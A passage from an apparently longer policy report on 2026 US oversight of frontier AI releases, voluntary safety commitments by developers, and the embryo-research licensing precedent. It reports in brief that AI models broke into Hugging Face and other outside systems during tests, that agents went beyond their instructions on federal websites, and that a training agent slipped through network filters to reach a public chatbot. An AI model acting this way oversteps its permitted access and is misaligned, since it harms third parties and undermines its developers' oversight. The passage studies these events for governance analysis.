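On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was for selected organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

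Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The government did not publish the letter or its own evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

The most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never on this scale.

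An export licence is a statutory licence, so for eighteen days Anthropic needed legal permission to let foreigners use its models, even though review under the executive order was voluntary. However, export control is an awkward way to regulate AI releases, because it restricts who can use a model rather than whether a company can release it. A developer that could check its users' nationality might have kept serving its American customers.

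The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW reported that the commerce secretary said in a letter, seen by Reuters, that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

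OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released only a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because approving a list of customers is a licensing decision, unlike simply receiving one.

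OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, in the words of an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The full release followed the next day.

### What is known about the framework

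The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, an official told Axios in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

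Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings. By their account, the framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published. A model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the developer would limit employees' access, and the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part.

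Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government would then see roughly what customers would get, but developers would have little time to fix a serious problem. A review just before launch also cannot prevent harm during development. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents during cybersecurity tests.

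The exclusion of open models is a larger gap. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts these models after release, so a developer could avoid review by publishing a model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can switch off a closed model in an evening, as Anthropic did. The exclusion also applies to the leading open Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those.

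It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. If Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable before launch, counts as one, its testing would have to wait until the American review was over. The UK did not respond when Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements after the August meeting. It is unclear whether any developer has since taken a model through the completed process. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to one of its models, but the framework did not exist yet.

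### The four elements applied

| Arrangement | Application before release | Published conditions | Possible refusal | Withdrawal for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No; the developer gives access | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | No; the developer gives access | No | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No | No | No |
| Order 14409 framework | Partly; the developer can ask whether a model is covered | No | None in the order | None in the order |
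| Restrictions of June and July 2026 | Partly; OpenAI showed officials its plans | No | In effect, for OpenAI's open launch | Yes, but Anthropic had broken no published condition |

None of the standing arrangements is a licensing scheme. The first three are testing or audit, and the framework is a notice-and-access scheme that resembles the opening stage of a licence application. The government's improvised actions in June and July were more like licensing than the framework was, because officials delayed one launch, suspended two models and later let all of them go ahead.

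No developer could have read the conditions for release in advance, whereas British clinics could at least read the VLA's guidelines before they applied. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What it would mean to decline

No developer has a legal duty to join the framework or sign a testing agreement, so both are voluntary in the sense defined earlier. Anthropic's compliance with the export directive was not voluntary. OpenAI's limited preview was legally voluntary, since officials only asked for it.

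What a developer would lose by declining is a separate question. A developer that thinks only about gains and losses will join when

$$C < A + (r - s) \times D$$

*C* is the burden of the review, including the delay, and *A* is the value of any privileges that come with joining. The chance that the government restricts the model is *r* if the developer declines and *s* if it joins. *D* is the developer's loss from a restriction.

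In an invented example, the review is a burden of 30 to the developer, the privileges are worth 10, and a restriction would mean a loss of 400. If joining reduces the chance of a restriction from 15 to 5 per cent, it lowers the expected loss by 40. Joining is then worth 50 in total, more than the burden of 30, so the developer joins. If joining doesn't change that chance, it is worth only 10, and the developer declines.

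A gap between *r* and *s* can arise without coercion, because the review might find a flaw that the developer can fix, making a later restriction less likely. Participation is coerced if officials raise *r* above what the model's risks justify to punish developers that decline. The dispute over whether the framework is voluntary is mostly about which of these explains the gap.

#### The argument that participation is coerced

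The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case for coercion. It argues that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when companies can release them, which together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. (Adam Conner wrote both this article and the one on open questions, so they are not independent.)

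The framework's design adds some pressure to join. Because the threshold is secret, a developer near the frontier may have to ask whether its model is covered, and asking starts the process. Developers that join also help choose the trusted partners, which are likely to include critical infrastructure operators that could become valuable customers. The order separately directs agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A company that stayed out could miss some of this business.

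The order of events in June is stronger evidence. According to a Politico report cited by Bove, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then used export controls. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request to limit its launch, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". OpenAI said it saw the limited preview as the strongest path to wider availability.

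Anthropic also had other reasons to fear the government. The Pentagon had named it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, which open hostility from the administration could have disrupted. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

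These events don't quite show that the government punishes developers for refusing a review. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch, and officials restricted it anyway. Anthropic reportedly resisted a request to withdraw a model already on sale, but nobody has reported that it refused to provide access. In the formula, *s* was clearly above zero, so joining did not guarantee that a model would escape restriction. A developer might conclude that the government could stop its model whether or not it took part, and so have less reason to join.

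OpenAI's experience suggests that cooperation still helped. Some customers could use its model during a 13-day preview, while Anthropic had to suspend Fable for all users for 18 days. But the companies' attitudes were not the only difference between the two cases, since officials thought they had evidence of a jailbreak in Fable.

The Center for American Progress also calls the government's action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the executive order's promise not to create mandatory licensing. The action does contradict the spirit of the order, but probably not its text, because the Commerce Department seems to have used a power from a different law, which the order left intact.

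#### The argument that the scheme is empty

The opposite view is that a developer can ignore the framework. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasised that the order does not let the government approve or block a launch. The order also contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and section 3 gives the NSA no means of demanding a model that a developer has not submitted.

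The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Reporters learned a few weeks later that the scheme excluded open models, so a gap from too narrow a definition is likely.

Even a developer that joins commits to very little. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a dangerous capability on the thirtieth day, so the developer could still release the model on schedule. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so the consequences of refusing remain untested.

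The framework itself is empty, as some argue, but the powers behind it do put developers under pressure. The American arrangement is therefore a voluntary consultation with a statutory backstop. The backstop is strong, as Anthropic discovered, but officials can use it without warning or a published reason. It also gives the government far more influence over a company that depends on American contracts and investors than over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights.

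This makes it hard to treat high participation as a success for voluntary licensing. If every major American developer submits its models next year, some may do so because they find the reviews useful and others because of what happened in June 2026. Only a refusal would show how voluntary the scheme is, and the companies with the most to lose are unlikely to refuse.

### Who benefits from secrecy

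In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Three of the companies subject to the rules had commented on a draft, but officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

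A company that knows the rules can plan a launch around the review, budget for secure storage and perhaps design its safeguards with the reviewers in mind. If it commented on a draft, it may also have steered the rules towards what it already does. The public cannot check whether this happened without seeing the draft, the comments and the final text.

Secrecy probably does only modest harm to small developers for now. Unnamed sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, and open-source developers are apparently exempt. Secrecy would matter more to a company about to reach the frontier with a closed model. It could learn only weeks before launch that it needed secure facilities and a month's delay, though its larger rivals had known since August.

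Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and if officials also kept the list secret, outsiders would struggle to notice such favouritism. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that seldom agrees with the Center, also objected to a framework whose criteria and partners the public would not know.

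There are good security reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. A hostile government could use the test questions to learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most, and any question based on an unrepaired software flaw would help criminals exploit that flaw. The Congressional Research Service also warned that attackers may target the federal systems that hold sensitive details of the models, which is a reason to protect the security arrangements too.

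But these reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. Publishing which offices conduct a review, how a company can contest a designation or what qualifies someone as a trusted partner would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is true but does not explain the decision to withhold the framework. British ministers defended confidentiality in pesticide clearance for years before one of them conceded that it had damaged the scheme's credibility.

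The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark while keeping it secret. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and they could assess the NSA's standards without depending on money from developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra check would take up scarce time in a review that lasts at most 30 days, unless the centres did it before any model arrived.

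## How far AI developers have kept voluntary commitments

AI companies had been making safety promises to governments for almost three years before the executive order of June 2026. These public commitments are the best record of what frontier developers do when no law compels them, although they are not licences.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have people attack their models to look for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they promised to research societal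 risks and use AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The administration meant the commitments to be interim. Companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Congress has not passed a law to replace them. FedScoop later asked the signatories whether they would keep to the commitments under President Trump. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

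The wording was loose. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. On a literal reading, a company that stayed behind the frontier had promised very little about its models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The commitments had no penalties of their own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that broke a public promise might face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

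### Scoring the companies' public conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise about model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

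The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
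| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score, for labelling, is inflated because many companies earned full marks without making any models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. The bottom score, for weight security, is uncertain because Wang and colleagues also give it as 17 per cent. The two figures differ because Palantir gets full marks in one part of the paper and zero in another.

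The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, while those that signed that September scored 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, the higher scores are poor evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. For instance, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which companies do anyway to attract customers.

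The study's most serious limit is that it scored a lack of adequate public evidence as non-compliance, even though the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Of the 480 scores, 256 were positive. The 224 zeros include both broken promises and promises that companies may have kept without telling anyone. This matters most for weight security, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them.

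The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step regardless of what else the company was doing. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Public reporting is the fairest commitment to test, because it is the one under which the companies promised to publish. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Some of the other 11 may have had nothing to report under the commitment's literal wording, if they had released no model powerful enough to be covered.

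### The Seoul commitments and what companies published

Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

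METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that four more companies joined later. Because the commitment was to publish, it is much easier to check than the White House commitments. The following count comes from METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025.

| | Published a framework | Published something related | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original signatories | 10 | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) |
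| 4 later signatories | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) | 0 | 2 (01.AI, Minimax) |

Six of the 16 original signatories had still not published what they promised ten months after the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met the promise in full. METR lists both Meta and xAI as having frameworks. The two counts differ partly because METR counted companies that had published a framework, while the Midas Project checked whether it contained everything promised.

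Developers were also slow to provide the access to models they had promised. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Britain's institute did later test Fable 5 before launch, so the poor first year does not show that the commitment failed.

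*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what the 12 published frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so immature science cannot fully explain the low scores.

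These are scores for promises on paper, and a company could do more or less than its framework requires. The benchmark is also demanding, and one of the researchers helped to devise it. But some of the findings don't depend on the benchmark. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, which is hard to square with the Seoul promise to stop in the extreme case. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. (Anthropic's agreement with its embedded evaluators in October 2026 went some way towards this.)

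### How developers revised their frameworks

The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Stelling and colleagues found that two companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances with a statement that it "may" do so.

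Google DeepMind removed numbers from some of its thresholds. One had specified AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, but the new version specified only a substantial acceleration over historical rates. The company also allowed itself to justify a release by arguing that its model added little to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer reasons this way, each can lower its standards because the others have. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' internal practice may not have changed.

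Anthropic made the most disputed revision. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of capability. The policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

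Anthropic also weakened some other promises, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Protecting model weights against theft by foreign states became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a promise by Anthropic. The policy had also required the company to make a documented case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the documented case is only a recommendation.

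Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Some safeguards would be impossible without collective action, and the government was not moving to require them.
- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
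- It could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that complying was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The policy adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the less careful ones take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also thought the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a pause.

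In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any more effective ones that a competitor adopted at a similar cost. Anthropic then made further revisions to the policy, and the latest version as of 8 July was its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

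Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. One critic, quoted in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The company's defenders could point to a clause, present since the policy's second version, that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They still preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept, though they worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

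Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul commitments required. But those commitments also included a promise to stop in the extreme case, and Anthropic hardly strengthened that promise by dropping its own commitment to pause. It met the safeguards it could manage, then rewrote its policy before reaching the rest. By contrast, a clinic that disliked the VLA's guidelines could ignore them, but it couldn't rewrite them and remain in good standing.

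OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face and its next model, Astra, approached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the company's computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI therefore declared a threshold crossed even though doing so was expensive, which Anthropic had suggested companies would be reluctant to do.

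It is less clear who inside OpenAI enforces the framework. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The threat of fines gives companies an incentive to keep their commitments, but also to commit to less.

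### Disclosures and pauses in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models also entered other companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

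It counts in the companies' favour that they made these embarrassing admissions when lawmakers were already pressing the laboratories to slow down. But a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers has to expect that the owner may notice, and it usually looks better if the company discloses the break-in first.

OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence of restraint, because a developer gives up more by stopping work than by admitting a mistake. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this pause to July, but Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks.

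The second began on 20 September. An AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

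Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The full pause lasted about six of those days, since Condon reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

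No regulator ordered OpenAI to stop, and Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". So a frontier developer will sometimes accept a real loss when the law doesn't require it. In terms of the earlier compliance condition, the burden was large but brief, and OpenAI was also protecting itself, since another escape could have done it far more damage than losing a week. No developer has faced the much harder test of pausing for several months over a danger only to other people.

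OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This rule would be stricter than those in most of the 12 frameworks. However, the company called a full safety case an aspiration, and a developer that judges its own safety case has not sought outside permission.

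Developers' written commitments were a poor guide to their conduct in 2026. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework but withdrew its commitment to pause, while OpenAI, whose framework let its leaders accept remaining risks, stopped twice.

The number of unreported incidents is unknown. The 25 September disclosure concerned OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, so the public learned of it weeks or months late. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Condon reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this. A company can disclose only the incidents it detects, and nobody outside can check whether it disclosed all of those. Anthropic's four incidents could therefore be all that occurred or a small fraction of the total.

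## Whether the embryo research precedent applies to frontier AI

There is no good evidence that any embryo laboratory defied the VLA during its six years, and Parliament then passed a law that let the research continue. Someone who wants a similar body for frontier AI could argue from this precedent as follows:

1. A voluntary body kept nearly all British embryo researchers within agreed limits.
2. It did so through pressures that we can identify, such as fear of a ban and dependence on public grants.
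3. Frontier AI developers face comparable pressures.
4. The failures that remain would be tolerable.
5. A voluntary stage makes a sound law more likely.

The argument from the embryo research precedent is that frontier AI should also have a voluntary licensing stage. This holds only if no adequate law is available sooner, because a good statutory regulator that could start work soon would be better than a body without powers.

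### What the VLA achieved, and how

The evidence doesn't support "nearly all", because nobody knows how many laboratories stayed out and none could yet have broken the 14-day limit. But researchers also accepted a rule that did burden them, which required them to seek approval for each project and explain why animal research wasn't enough. It is probably true that the researchers who joined mostly kept to the rules and that no serious outsider came to light. Even this weaker claim holds only for laboratories, since at least one clinic defied the limit on embryo transfers.

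The second premise is only partly supported, because nobody can say which of the pressures on researchers mattered most. AI developers don't face all of those pressures. If they did, a supporter could reasonably reply that it doesn't matter which was most important.

### The pressures on AI developers

Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no research council can end a project by withholding a grant. In this respect, developers resemble the private clinics that gave the VLA the most trouble. Governments have other ways to hurt them. Mondaq warned that a developer outside the American framework risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

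Embryo researchers feared Enoch Powell's Bill because it would have ended their work. American developers have less to fear from Congress, at least for now. President Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI as "rendered obsolete". Some developers say they want a law, and those who mean it have no reason to behave well to prevent that law. In June OpenAI called for a binding national framework with mandatory testing before release, according to The Decoder.

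A developer may still fear something harsher, such as being ordered to withdraw a model, as the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to do that same month. But officials have wide discretion over such orders, so a developer can reduce the threat by staying on good terms with them as well as by being careful, and only being careful protects the public.

Frontier AI companies are under pressure from lawsuits, which embryo laboratories hardly felt. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic told potential investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", by Duball's account. British drug companies were in a similar position after thalidomide, and they complied with a voluntary committee.

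Both fields also have few practitioners, which favours applying the precedent. Only about ten British clinics did embryo research in 1986, and only six companies signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026. A small staff can visit all the members of a group that size. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, suspect that approval regulation works best where a few firms dominate, and they expect the rising price of training to keep the number of frontier developers low. They also note that more efficient training methods, and cheap modifications that make an existing model more capable, could increase that number.

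AI developers have no equivalent of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American drug regulation relies heavily on doctors, whose profession sets standards for using drugs, and on insurers, who mostly pay for treatment by recognised providers. AI engineers do not need a licence to practise, and a company that ignored its peers could still hire staff and sell its products.

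The largest difference between embryo research and frontier AI is rivalry. British embryologists competed to publish first, but a month's delay did not lose them a market. RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation of AI security is adequate. Rivalry between countries also makes governments reluctant to carry out their threats. The Next Web reported that in May Trump cancelled the signing of a stricter draft order over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

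A supporter of voluntary licensing could answer that competitors sometimes police each other when a disaster at one firm would hurt them all. Embryologists had this reason to care how their peers behaved, but two commercial industries provide better evidence.

### Aviation and nuclear power

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power and draws four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. It concludes that voluntary initiatives could play an important role in governing frontier AI because the firms have expertise and resources that can help with emerging risks. Five of its seven recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers founded, and two are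 for national regulators.

The nuclear case began with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plant owners realised that the public would blame all of them for one owner's mistake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Joseph Rees, calls them "hostages of each other". The owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements. An owner must belong to INPO to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections influence the premium. Serious incidents have since fallen sharply, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, called INPO's process "way more intrusive"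 than anything his own agency does.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) lists the conditions that made this work: peer pressure, a shared dependence on fragile public trust, and a standing threat of government action. INPO once used that threat to get two senior executives at a plant owner dismissed, by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke the owner's licence.

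The risk of dying on an American airline has been almost zero over the past five years, according to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (The Conversation). Higgins credits shared safety data, an understanding that airlines do not compete on safety, and cooperation between companies, workers and government. A legal scholar cited in *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes that AI regulators copy aviation by keeping incident reports separate from liability and giving investigations to an independent authority. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself describes AI's arrangements for sharing safety information as at an early stage.

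The airline and nuclear industry bodies are good examples of rivals cooperating on safety, but they are weak evidence for voluntary licensing before a statute. Airlines and nuclear plants already needed government licences, and the industry bodies added to that system. The VLA had no regulator to which it could leak information. INPO is evidence for a voluntary body that works alongside a statutory one, or at least has a statutory backstop.

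American power companies also found cooperation easier than AI developers would. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to another plant owner. Even so, they created no effective safety body until after a major accident, although federal law had made plant owners share the bill for such an accident since 1975.

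A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Camacho quotes a former federal official who said newcomers had not yet seen the benefits of membership and tended to think of it as red tape. One start-up said it was "too early" to commit. INPO replied that it was in talks with most of the leading companies, so some may join before they generate any electricity. Still, membership was universal among firms that remembered an accident but rare among firms that had never run a plant, and most AI companies are more like these newcomers.

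AI developers face some pressures to comply that embryo researchers did not. However, they lack the grants and the shared profession that made embryo laboratories follow the rules, and they have far more to lose by waiting.

### The failures that would remain

When a fertility clinic defied the VLA, its own patients bore the risk. A careless AI developer can harm people who have never used its products. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into another company. A voluntary body that misses one practitioner in ten could therefore be adequate for fertility treatment but not for AI.

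In an invented example, ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 per cent. A voluntary body then recruits nine of the ten and makes them perfectly safe, which cuts the annual risk to 2 per cent. That is a great improvement. But if the tenth developer stays out for ten years, the chance that it causes a disaster at some point in the decade is also 18 per cent. If a law brings it in after two years, the chance is only 4 per cent.

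These numbers are based on the assumption that the outsider is no more careless than the rest, which favors the scheme. Good intentions would not solve the problem either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that at least one developer gets it wrong rises with the number of well-meaning developers who decide separately whether a model is safe to release.

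#### Measuring the limit

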